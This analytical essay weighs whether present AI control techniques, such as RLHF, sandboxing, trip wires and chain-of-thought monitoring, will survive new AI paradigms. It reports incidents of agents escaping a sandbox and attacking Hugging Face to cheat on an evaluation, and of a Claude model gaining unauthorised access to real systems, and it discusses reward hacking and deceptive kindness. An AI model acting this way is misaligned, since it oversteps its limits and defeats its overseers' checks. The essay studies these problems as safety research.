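Other industries already have a practice for examining arguments of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks.

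A defeater is a reason to doubt a safety case. Some defeaters are reasons to think a claim is false, such as a harmful plan that the reviewers missed last week. Others are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, the AI reviewer may have caught every planted plan, but planted plans may be easier to spot than real ones. A capability state that makes an assumption false is a defeater for the safety case of any future system that relies on the assumption.

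The burden of proof is different, though. The developer has to show that the system is safe enough, so a critic can raise a plausible defeater and leave the developer to answer it. A critic who claims that present research will be useless has to support that claim, which includes addressing how much work repair would take and the timing. The same observation might therefore justify delaying a release but not abandoning a research programme.

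Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate too much on deployment. They argue that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They want the safety case to run from the start of development until the system is retired. This seems right for assumptions that growing capability can falsify, since they might be true at release and false two years later. They also warn against "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms a decision, and I think a list of defeaters could easily become the same kind of exercise.

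### Three claims that sound alike

The critic also has to say how many techniques a development is supposed to break. Let B(D, T) mean that development D breaks technique T, and let ∀ mean "for every" and ∃ mean "there is".

| Claim | In symbols | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Some development breaks this technique | ∃D B(D, T) | This technique survives every development |
| Each technique has its own breaking development | ∀T ∃D B(D, T) | Some technique survives every development |
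| One development breaks all techniques | ∃D ∀T B(D, T) | Whatever development comes, some technique survives it |

Each claim in the table follows from the one below it, but not the other way around. For example, a system that learns to threaten people defeats the reward button, but this ability makes no difference to the car that only predicts what an expert driver would do. Better methods for pursuing a stated driving goal outperform the imitating car, but they don't affect the button. Each technique therefore has a development that breaks it, but neither development breaks both.

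The order of the quantifiers matters because Christiano poses a different problem for each possible AI. If people can choose a new technique for each AI, it may not matter much that every technique fails on some AI. A critic who claims that control will fail has to show that some AI will arrive for which no technique works.

It is easier to argue that all *present* techniques will fail, because their number is limited. The chance that they all fail depends heavily on whether they share assumptions. Suppose a laboratory has five techniques, a different development would break each one, and each development has a 50% chance of happening. If the developments are independent, the laboratory has a 97% chance of losing at least one technique but only a 3% chance of losing all five. But if all five techniques assume that people can recognise a bad answer, a single development with the same 50% chance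 could break them all, which would raise the chance of losing all five to 50%.

The claim that no technique could ever work is much harder to support. In 2016 Christiano, replying to researchers who thought it was probably infeasible to align human-level AI built by known methods, said that claims like "problem X can't be solved" are very hard to get right because they have to hold for every possible way of solving the problem, including ways nobody has invented. He compared them to the claim that a computer system can't be compromised. The claim that a technique will survive every future development faces the same difficulty, since a single counterexample would disprove it.

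### What one impossibility proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many techniques at once, so it is a natural way to support a universal claim. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers several such proofs. It treats an AI system as a policy, a rule that gives an output for every input, and measures the policy's error as the share of inputs with an unsafe output. Its main assumptions are that systems can represent very complicated rules, that a safe system does not cause a catastrophe on any input, and that society will tolerate less error as systems become more capable.

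One result concerns checking whether a policy is safe. Yao takes a logical formula with m variables and builds a policy that gives a safe output whenever the formula is true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m settings of its variables. Deciding whether a formula is true for every setting is coNP-complete, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. So nobody knows a fast method for checking every possible policy.

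This result is correct, but it is too weak to support the paper's conclusions. It applies to a checker that must handle every policy, including those built to be hard to check. A laboratory only has to check the policies it trains, and it may be able to train them to be easier to check.

The proof also covers only error tolerances below 2^−m, because a formula might be false for just one of the 2^m settings. Yao expects society to demand an error rate of one in a billion for high-impact systems. That is below 2^−m only if m is 29 or less, in which case there are at most 537 million inputs and a computer could try them all. With more variables, the proof no longer applies at this tolerance, contrary to Yao's claim that such tolerances fall within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. Three billion random inputs without a failure would then give 95% confidence that the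 error rate is below one in a billion, provided that someone can recognise an unsafe output.

Yao replies to objections about average cases by arguing that capable systems will search for the rare inputs where safety fails. This is a good reason to worry about worst cases, but it doesn't extend the proof to larger tolerances.

Two of the paper's other theorems show why the order of the quantifiers matters. One, which is true, has the form ∀T ∃D: for every finite set of tests T, there is a policy D that passes them all but is catastrophically unsafe on some other input. Adding that input to the tests will catch this policy, but another unsafe policy will pass the longer list.

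The other theorem, which has the form ∃D ∀T, is false as stated. It claims that for any list of alignment techniques, a single policy defeats them all. Yao constructs a policy with a separate set of inputs for each technique. On each set, the policy does the opposite of what a known safe policy would do once modified by that technique. But the technique can also modify Yao's policy. A technique that replaces every policy with one that always refuses produces a safe policy, even when given Yao's. That technique is useless, and a better theorem would require the modified policy to stay useful, but Yao's proof doesn't use that condition. Even a corrected version would have to show that training is likely to produce a policy that defeats every technique on the list.

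Yao also claims that the safe settings of a network have measure zero, which means that a random choice would have zero probability of being safe. The proof relies on the network's safety margin changing continuously with its settings. But if the margin is larger than required, continuity implies that the network stays safe under any small enough change, so the safe settings around it have positive measure. In Yao's experiment, which used simpler policies and a looser standard, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold. Safe policies were rare in that sample, but laboratories don't choose their policies at random.

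The paper also argues that safety engineering requires a complete list of the ways a system can fail, so no AI system could count as safety-critical in the engineering sense. Feakins and colleagues disagree, saying that frontier AI fits the basic definition of a safety-critical system in some uses. They describe safety engineering as reducing risk to an acceptable level, which demands less than perfect safety on every input.

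Yao's paper suggests three responses, one of which is to develop systems that are safe by construction, so that nobody has to check their behaviour against a specification afterwards. Nobody can yet describe such a system in any detail, but a proof that control is impossible would also have to rule it out.

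## The argument from unknown techniques

Written out in full, the critic's warning about unknown techniques has three steps:

1. Powerful AI will rest on techniques that nobody can foresee now.
2. Those techniques will differ from present ones in ways that matter for control.
3. So control techniques built for foreseeable systems will fail.

Step 1 has to be about the first systems powerful enough that failing to control them would be a disaster, because almost everyone accepts that techniques will change eventually.

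Step 2 has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that new techniques will change something control researchers care about. This is easy to believe, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because the change may not affect any particular control technique. The strong reading is that, for every current control technique, new techniques will invalidate an assumption it depends on. The conclusion follows from this, but step 2 then assumes nearly everything the critic set out to show.

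### Whether powerful AI needs a new technique

In 2016 Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He knew of no convincing argument against it, and he thought the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms given a lot of computation can do surprisingly well. He also imagined forcing someone in 1990 to write down a concrete way AGI might work. He thought that person could easily have put 10–20% on the methods he called prosaic in 2016, or 20–40% if asked to guess what prosaic AGI in particular would look like.

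These figures are compatible with step 1. Someone who gives prosaic AGI a 15% probability still gives 85% to everything else, and Christiano needed only enough probability to make the prosaic case worth studying. The figures for 1990 were reconstructed in 2016, when deep learning was already succeeding, so hindsight may have raised them. But if they are roughly right, a careful forecaster could have given substantial probability to the right family of methods decades ahead.

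Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes one of the most detailed recent cases for step 1 in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He points out that no AI of the time could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. People can do this, so some algorithm can. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and the design of the whole brain has to be simple enough to fit in a small genome. Yet brains of this one design invented farming, science and rockets, and nobody knows how these brains work. Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered, and guesses it is "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

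The brain is good evidence that another route to superintelligence exists. But step 1 also requires that language models not reach it first. Byrnes believes they never will, with any amount of extra training, though he gives no argument for this and adds that he could be wrong.

One objection is that if such an algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now, given the money at stake. Byrnes replies that simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time. His examples are wheels on suitcases and the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, a weekly survey of AI news, reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have since proved the hypothesis, and that a computer can check the proof. Byrnes is still right that a large prize doesn't guarantee quick success.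 But he also expected language models to remain ordinary research aids, like a search engine, and this result counts against that. It is weaker evidence that they will soon discover a new learning algorithm, because a computer can check a proof line by line, while a learning algorithm has to be tested in experiments.

Yann LeCun also expects AI to move away from language models. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports his view that these models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will change. He repeated the point in November 2026 with a calculation, reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) at three bytes each, which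 comes to 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, which comes to 115 terabytes. LeCun rounds both totals to roughly 100.

He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Byte counts are a crude measure of what a learner can get from data, because one moment of vision is usually very similar to the next. His conclusion also covers only text, so it leaves open what a language model could do if it learned from video or from trial and error too.

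Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, thinks the change has already happened. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he says that companies have surrounded their models with conventional code since late 2023. The source code of Anthropic's programming assistant, which became public by accident, had more than 500,000 lines. One study estimated that 98.4% of this was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. The share of code is weak evidence of which part gives the system its ability. But if Marcus is right, the new approach combines two old ones, neural networks and conventional code, and control researchers can study it today. They can also read the code that sets the system's permissions, which might make some of their work easier.

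So all three can say something about what comes after pure language models. LeCun names an architecture, and Marcus points to products on sale. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, describes his "brain-like AGI" as an undiscovered kind of model-based reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a system learns how its surroundings work and uses reward to choose between plans. Step 1 says that nobody can foresee the new techniques, but they are partly foreseeable if these descriptions are even roughly right. If the descriptions are all wrong, the critic can't use them as evidence and has only the general fact that technology often surprises people.

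The best objection to step 1 concerns incentives. Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI, notes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that language models still improve with scale. While this continues, laboratories have little reason to pursue other approaches. If it stops, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, after which progress resumes where it left off.

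News from November 2026 gives this some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, quotes a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the company "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not. If they do arrive this way, the first very powerful systems will have come from known techniques. Those systems could then quickly discover techniques that are unknown today, so the critic's warning might apply to their successors.

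### How soon a new approach might arrive

Alexander is replying to people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore far away. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. He gives the results but omits the short derivation.

Suppose an approach has lasted a years and will last T more, and that we are looking at it at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed, a/(a + T), is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The approach lasts more than t further years exactly when this fraction is below a/(a + t), so

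P(T > t) = a/(a + t).

Setting this to one half gives t = a, so the median wait equals the approach's present age. The chance of a replacement reaches 25% when the formula falls to three quarters, at t = a/3. Alexander dates language models from 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind them. With a = 9, the median is nine years and the 25% point is three years. He dates modern deep learning from 2010. With a = 16, the median is 16 years and the 25% point is 5.3 years, which he rounds to five. His figures therefore follow from the rule.

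The formula also gives a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 3a, which is 27 years for language models and 48 for deep learning. The dates below come from Alexander's list of landmarks, and ages are counted to 2026.

| Starting event | Age in years | 25% chance by | Median wait | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| RLHF and chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
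| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The median ranges from two to 59 years, depending on the starting event. Alexander chose the transformer because sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong there, and he chose deep learning as a larger change for comparison. Those choices are reasonable for a forecast of AGI, but the critic needs to forecast changes that disrupt control techniques, which may not be the changes that most improve ability. Written chains of thought, for example, are a fairly small step by the standards of this list, but they gave overseers something new to read.

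The rule itself is also doubtful here, because people ask how long an approach will last once it has become successful and while it is still in use, not at random moments. If they usually ask in the middle of its life, very short and very long waits are both less likely than the formula implies.

Alexander thinks the rapid growth in the number of researchers makes his estimate an upper bound. If we assume that yearly research effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and will continue to do so, and apply the rule to total effort instead of calendar time, the median wait falls from nine years to 2.7, because the field would do as much work in those 2.7 years as it did in the past nine.

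But Alexander also says that growth in the number of researchers usually cancels out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so that advances come at roughly constant intervals. This is hard to reconcile with Lindy's law. If advances come at random but at a constant average rate, the age of the current approach doesn't help predict when the next one will arrive, and we would estimate the rate from several past intervals. Under Lindy's law, a nine-year-old approach has a 10% chance of being replaced within a year, and if it survives nine more years, that chance falls to about 5%.

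For a nine-year-old approach, the formula gives only a 38% probability to the range that Byrnes calls probable, 5 to 25 years from now. Alexander's calculation is a good argument against being sure that a new approach is decades away, but it is too uncertain for a laboratory to use in predicting whether its present control techniques will last three more years or thirty.

### What a new technique would have to break

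Some control techniques depend on how present systems work. Besides chain-of-thought monitoring, Grace Kind's *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) mentions methods for interpreting a transformer's internals, which might not work on another kind of network. A fully symbolic system might have no network to interpret. In these cases, Kind writes, researchers might have to start over.

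That is a good defence of step 2 on its weak reading, but it doesn't establish step 3, because other techniques require much less. People could still grade the results of a world model's plans, for example. Keeping a system off the internet works if the barrier holds, which depends on what the system can do and hardly at all on whether it contains a transformer. Kind also mentions that present language models could help align their successors, which would make some repairs easier.

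The critic can reply that techniques rest on many assumptions, several of which nobody has noticed, so a large change will probably break one of them. If a technique has ten assumptions and each independently has a 90% chance of holding under a new approach, all ten will hold only 35% of the time. With three assumptions, the figure is 73%. The argument can therefore have some force even when the critic can't say which assumption will fail. But it doesn't address whether the technique would then stop working as promised, or how hard the repair would be.

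Byrnes does much better in his second essay, because he names an assumption about where a system's competent behaviour comes from. Training on human text turns what a language model observes directly into what it does, so if people would write a certain word next, the model will too. RLHF then selects from the behaviour this training produced. Byrnes thinks kind behaviour in human writing is mostly sincere, so raters who reward kind answers mostly reinforce behaviour that stays kind, even though they couldn't tell it apart from behaviour that is kind only until there is a chance for betrayal.

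Byrnes uses partly invented numbers for a hard mathematical proof to illustrate how much of a model's improvement comes from imitation. An untrained network might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. The probability rises to 0.1% after the model has learned from text, to 1% after training on feedback, and to 30% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. On a logarithmic scale, learning from text accounts for about 95% of the improvement. Byrnes says 99%, but the difference hardly affects his point.

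Byrnes describes a brain-like AGI that would get none of its behaviour by imitating text in this way. It would learn facts about people as it learns facts about waterfalls, and use them to pursue whatever its reward function made attractive. Rewarding kind behaviour would then mostly select for systems that act kindly while doing so benefits them. Fixing this would require a reward function that makes kindness attractive for its own sake, and Byrnes says that nobody knows how to write one. He also expects the new approach to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most, which would leave little time to learn how.

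This meets nearly every part of the test in the previous section. It gives a technique, an assumption, a description of the system that would make the assumption false, and reasons to think that repair would be slow. The weakest parts are the description and the timing. A long reply under Byrnes's first essay argues that an early version of any new approach would be weaker, and that developers would combine it with language models or train it partly by imitation to get useful results sooner. Some of the behaviour that RLHF relies on might then survive. The reply also points out that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range, and estimates that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself both games, would need 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play at Go.

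Byrnes's argument is as strong as it is because he describes the future technique, so it is no longer an argument from *unknown* techniques. He also thinks that more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could make the same assumption less true of language models, since it rewards success by any means. Developers already train models this way, so RLHF might stop working because of a foreseeable development, before anyone introduces a new approach.

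### A disagreement between two safety researchers

In 2025 John Wentworth and Ryan Greenblatt, who both work on AI safety, argued online about whether a paradigm shift would undo present safety work. Greenblatt began by observing that many fields advance through small improvements that fit together. Better training data, optimisers and hardware each make AI more capable, and they can mostly be combined freely. He accepted that paradigm shifts can invalidate a lot of earlier work, and that they had done so at some point in every field he listed. But he found it unclear whether this would happen in AI safety before AI made human researchers obsolete.

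Wentworth replied that fields progress this way only after someone has solved their central problem, and he thinks no one has done that yet in AI safety. He called it "extremely obvious and very overdetermined" that a shift would come before superintelligence.

They disagree less about this than it first appears. Greenblatt agreed that new paradigms would probably arrive before AI became wildly superhuman, if only because AI systems would be doing so much research. But he doubted that new paradigms would be needed by then, and he cared mainly about an earlier date, when people could hand over the remaining technical work to AI. If present techniques last until the handover, AI systems will be the ones who have to deal with later changes.

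Much therefore depends on whether the handover would be safe. Wentworth thinks that early AIs doing research would produce work that looks good on a shallow review but isn't. In his view, people would notice the problems only if they understood for themselves what carries over to new paradigms, and by then they would have solved the hard part. Greenblatt thinks people could judge whether the AIs are trustworthy without checking that particular research. He guessed that careful, laborious use of present strategies could reduce the risk from handing off to superintelligence to perhaps 25%. Neither offered measurements on this point.

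Wentworth came closest to meeting the test when he asked whether a vastly superhuman system would, like present ones, run on neural networks, use differentiable calculations (as the usual training methods require), or use human language internally. Existing techniques do rely on these assumptions. But his example was a computer the size of Jupiter, and Greenblatt readily agreed that nobody would build one with machine learning. The example doesn't show that the assumptions would fail for the first systems that could replace human researchers, which are the ones Greenblatt had in mind.

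Greenblatt also said he would count keeping to deep learning so that present tools still applied as success, even if another technique were more competitive. Wentworth granted that someone could try this but thought it very unlikely to happen. It would not close Christiano's gap, so it would work only if everyone with access to the more competitive technique agreed not to use it.

### How much the argument establishes

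The three-step argument fails the test as it stands because it includes no specific control technique or assumption. It can't show that present work will be useless, but it can give a laboratory reason to trust its techniques less, and a rough calculation indicates by how much. Suppose language models would reach some dangerous level of ability in ten years if nothing replaced them. By Alexander's rule, a change as large as the transformer has a 53% chance of coming first. If such a change has a 50% chance of breaking a given control technique, and the repair then has a 50% chance of coming too late, the laboratory faces about a 13% risk of losing that technique when it needs it.

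A risk of that size would justify some preparation, though hardly giving up on the technique. But the two figures of 50% are invented, and the argument offers no way to improve them. If both were 90%, the risk would be 43%, and if both were 10%, it would be about 0.5%. Better figures would have to come from somewhere else, such as the record of how earlier changes in AI affected the control techniques of their day.

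## What earlier changes in technique did to the problem

AI has already changed technique completely once. In the 1970s many researchers worked on expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers write after interviewing specialists. A medical program might contain a rule that a fever and a stiff neck suggest meningitis. Today's language models learn from data, and nobody can find a list of such rules inside them.

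Christiano had heard people use this history to argue against his policy of working on existing techniques. They objected that anyone who followed the policy back then would have studied control for expert systems, and that this work would do little good now. Arbital reproduces their objection.

### The expert-systems objection

Christiano didn't reply that the work would still be useful. He said that research on controlling expert systems sounded pretty good to him compared with an equal head start on foundational questions. The disagreement, he thought, might come down to three things:

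- How likely was it that rule-based AI would go far beyond human level? Christiano considered 3%, 10% and 30%, and thought that even 10% would have been quite pessimistic at the time.
- Which kind of research would be more relevant to present systems? He thought they were about equal, because both would rest on assumptions that fit present systems badly.
- How much is a ten-year head start on foundational questions worth? He thought very little, because researchers could catch up now with some extra work. Ten years of work on expert systems would have mattered far more if those systems had become powerful in the 1980s.

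A simple comparison shows which of these matters most. Let p be the chance that expert systems would have become that powerful. Let A be the advantage of concrete research over foundational research if they had, and B the advantage of foundational research if they had not. Concrete research was the better bet if

pA > (1 − p)B.

Christiano puts B close to zero, which makes concrete research the better choice even if p is small. But when p is small, a small B is enough to reverse that conclusion. If p is 10%, foundational research is better once B exceeds 1/9 of A, and if p is 3%, 1/32 of A is enough. So his reply depends heavily on the claim that foundational work from the 1970s would be no more useful today than work on expert systems. He offered that claim as an impression, and said he didn't know which of the three points the disagreement was about.

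The critic asks what would have survived, and the answer depends on the control technique. Suppose a researcher in 1975 had written a program that searched an expert system for dangerous rules. The program would be useless on a neural network, which has no such rules, so this case would be graded as a new object or new evidence. If the researcher had instead compared the system's advice with that of specialists on a set of test cases, laboratories could make the same kind of comparison today, which is reapplication. Both projects are imaginary, so this is a weak test, but some methods would probably have survived even the largest change in the history of AI.

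### Five problems from 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. They discussed the problems in terms of reinforcement learning and supervised learning to keep them concrete, but they expected similar problems in other kinds of AI.

Their examples have recognisable counterparts in language models. Two in the table come from 2026 incidents that Tim Hua, who works on AI alignment, has discussed. In one, a system of OpenAI agents escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Hua, it did so to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. In the other, Anthropic found three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during an evaluation and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real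 systems.

| Problem | The cleaning robot | A language-model counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker | Breaks into outside systems while working on a test |
| Reward hacking | Covers a mess so that it can't see it | Attacks another company to cheat on an evaluation |
| Scalable oversight | Can't ask people about every object it finds | Gives answers that its judges can't fully assess |
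| Safe exploration | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Tries a harmful command on a real computer during training |
| Distributional shift | Uses its office habits in a factory | Behaves differently in use than it did in tests |

The problems have lasted better than some of the proposed solutions. To prevent side effects, Amodei and colleagues considered penalising the robot for any difference between the room's current and initial states, but pointed out that such a robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. It is better to compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

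Another idea was to penalise "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent could control its surroundings. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses offers only one choice, whether to press it, so it counts as a single bit of empowerment.

These penalties need a numerical description of the robot's surroundings and a sensible way to measure changes in it. Both are hard to produce for an office, and harder for an agent that writes emails and software. Language models already contain a good deal of information about what people would mind, so laboratories have mostly relied on that and on training with feedback. Impact penalties fell out of favour without anyone having to prove that they couldn't work. As with the car that imitates its driver, something else became more useful.

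Other proposals depended less on the kind of AI. Amodei and colleagues suggested isolating an agent in a sandbox, and planting loopholes as trip wires to reveal an agent willing to exploit them. Laboratories can reapply both to language models, since both act on the agent's surroundings. The escape of the OpenAI agents was a serious sandbox failure, but a different kind of system with the same hacking skills could presumably have escaped too. Amodei and colleagues likewise worried that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise trip wires and avoid them.

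Scalable oversight has changed the most. In 2016 the main difficulty was time. A person could judge how well the office had been cleaned by inspecting it for a few hours, but nobody could do that for every training example. Now a judge may also be unable to assess an answer no matter how long they spend on it, and a model that predicts the judge's verdict can't help with that. The grade for the hardest tasks is therefore "new ideas", again because of what the systems can do.

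Oversight practice has changed as well. Hua quotes Anthropic's account of how it checked the training of its model Mythos Preview. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts, too many for any team of people to read, and summarised them with tools based on another Claude model. Oversight then takes less human work, but it also depends on the summaries not leaving out anything important.

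All five problems survived, but this is only modest evidence against the critic. "The designer specified the wrong objective" is so general that it could describe a failure in almost any machine, and people who learned the field from this list may describe new failures in its terms. Deep learning was also in use throughout the decade, so the record is weak evidence about the effects of a change as large as the one from expert systems to neural networks.

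### Learning from human preferences

A better test is to follow one control technique. One of the 2016 proposals for scalable oversight was a model that learns to predict the reward, so that people need to evaluate only a few examples. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this work on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The person could also call them equal or say that they couldn't be compared. The agent learned from a reward model trained on these choices, as in RLHF. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards, added up over each clip, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is

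P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This caps the probability at 95%, however far apart the totals are.

People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The average comparison took three to five seconds, so the 700 comparisons for a simulated robot took 35 to 58 minutes of human work. With about an hour of feedback, an agent learned to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. The 2017 team saved time by using short clips, and collected about 100 times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human effort.

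Christiano and colleagues already saw over-optimisation in their experiments. Agents could exploit weaknesses in the learned reward, and collecting new comparisons during training prevented this. They also tried to save effort by asking for comparisons of the clips on which several reward models disagreed most, but this made the results worse on some tasks.

RLHF for language models keeps the main parts of this design, but raters compare written answers, and the model has already learned from text. In 2022, five years after the robot experiments, chatbots trained with RLHF became widely available. The technique was still in use after a change in network architecture, a change in where models got their abilities, and a move from physical control to language.

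This change counts as reapplication, though it takes more human time. Gao and colleagues used 100,000 synthetic comparisons in their experiments on language models. At one minute each, people would have needed nearly 1,700 hours to make them. The robot and language tasks are too different to compare exactly, but a large laboratory can pay for either amount of work.

The technique survived because it needs only behaviour that people can judge and a system that training can change, whether that system moves a simulated leg or writes a letter. The first requirement is now harder to meet because systems do work that people struggle to judge. Raters would have had the same trouble with an expert system if it could have written equally difficult answers.

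RLHF is a convenient example for anyone defending present work because it is famous for having succeeded. Impact penalties were on the same 2016 list and led to little. Two cases are too few to give a survival rate, but they suggest that the previous section was wrong to give every control technique the same invented 50% chance of breaking. The chance should be lower for a technique that needs only behaviour that can be graded and a system that can be trained, and higher for one that depends on a particular way of describing the world or a particular part inside the machine.

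### A forecast made in advance

Christiano's post on unsupervised learning is useful because he wrote it before the change happened, so he couldn't use hindsight to say which assumptions were safe. He expected unsupervised learning to improve significantly before control became a serious problem, and asked whether his own feedback-based approach would still be relevant.

He recommended assuming that people could train systems on any task where they could give feedback on performance, and assuming very little else. Future systems might use data far more efficiently and learn a new word almost at once, but researchers shouldn't assume that their internal concepts would match human ones closely enough for people to state goals in terms of them. He thought existing unsupervised learning, which was mostly good prediction, might be the best single model of future unsupervised learning.

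He also thought feedback could stay important even if unsupervised learning became dominant. In one possibility he described, developers would use unsupervised learning to build useful representations, then supervised fine-tuning to get useful behaviour from them. This is close to how laboratories now make language models.

The researchers who expected machines to understand instructions in ordinary language were also largely right. Language models now do this routinely, though Christiano had not been persuaded that it was much more likely than not. Pretraining (the initial training on text) has made part of the control problem easier. Raters don't have to teach a model what "polite" means from scratch, because its training text included millions of polite and rude letters.

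A pretrained model can continue a rude letter as readily as a polite one. A researcher who had stopped working on feedback to wait for better unsupervised learning would have had models that could understand instructions, but would still have needed a way to make the models follow them. The later finding that RLHF can make models better at misleading people also fits Christiano's warning about systems that learn the labellers' mistakes.

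In this change, then, feedback techniques were reapplied, and they had less to accomplish. Christiano offered his view as research advice, not a strong forecast, and he hedged enough that it would have fit other outcomes too. Still, without knowing about transformers or chatbots, he described the next approach well enough to plan for it. That weakens the critic's premise that nobody can foresee the techniques that matter.

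### Whether language models refuted an older worry

If pretraining made control easier, we might expect people who had thought it very hard to change their minds. Matthew Barnett and several people at MIRI have argued at length about whether they should. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) concludes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger should probably regard alignment as easier than they once did.

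Barnett distinguishes between an AI that understands human values, a function that people can consult to find out how good or bad an outcome is, and an AI that cares about the function's output. A system that understands our values perfectly might still lie about them or stay silent, so its understanding alone doesn't provide such a function. Barnett doesn't claim that MIRI expected powerful AI to be ignorant of human values. In his view, MIRI said that both the function and the caring would be difficult to achieve, and GPT-4 showed that the function was easier than expected.

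He has good textual evidence. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and explained that the instruction left out many other things Mickey cared about. In an earlier story by Yudkowsky, a man whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from it, and the wish comes true in a way that harms her. GPT-4 usually avoids mistakes of this kind, because it acts on what people mean and can say which outcomes they would hate.

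MIRI's best reply is that the main difficulty was always getting an AI to care about what people value. Soares has long said that most of the problem is how to point a powerful mind at any target at all. As he remembers it, people expected an AI to read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they value. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, supports this by saying that a system clever enough to work out its makers' goals may not adopt them. It compares such a system to people who learn why evolution made sex pleasant and go on using contraception. GPT-4's good answers to moral questions are weak evidence about what it would do with much more power.

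The documents support both sides. MIRI treated specifying values as an unsolved problem, and it also carefully distinguished knowing values from caring about them. Barnett's claim about what GPT-4 achieved is more doubtful. He defines the task as specifying a function that a system can safely optimise, but his evidence is that GPT-4 judges ordinary outcomes about as well as an ordinary person.

A function can match ordinary human judgement and still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose it is right about 999 plans in 1,000, and a system searches a million plans for the one with the highest score. The function will misjudge about 1,000 of them, and the search will favour any bad plan that it mistakenly scores very highly. In the experiments with AI verifiers, training could likewise exploit even the stronger ones. Barnett anticipates the demand for a better-than-human function and calls it unreasonable,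 because MIRI's own stories were about ordinary human judgement. That is a fair point about the stories, but it doesn't stop a search from exploiting the function's errors.

A year later Barnett admitted that he had worded the post carelessly, and restated his claim more simply. He said that around 2015 many people on LessWrong expected an AI to pursue its given goal so literally that the result would be disastrous, and that language models generally don't do this. That is hard to deny, at least for everyday requests, where misunderstandings of what someone meant have either disappeared or become easy to fix. We still don't know whether a system would keep to our intentions when it had a strong reason not to. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle this, because the agents may have misjudged what their developers would allow, or may have judged correctly and gone ahead anyway.

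The dispute also bears on the hope that abstract research will stay useful as techniques change. Barnett suspects that people at MIRI expected machines to understand language only just before AGI, too late for that understanding to help with alignment. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect the abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to arrive so early, before AI could match people in general science. So even research that mentioned no particular technique may have assumed that abilities would appear in a certain order, and language models proved that assumption wrong.

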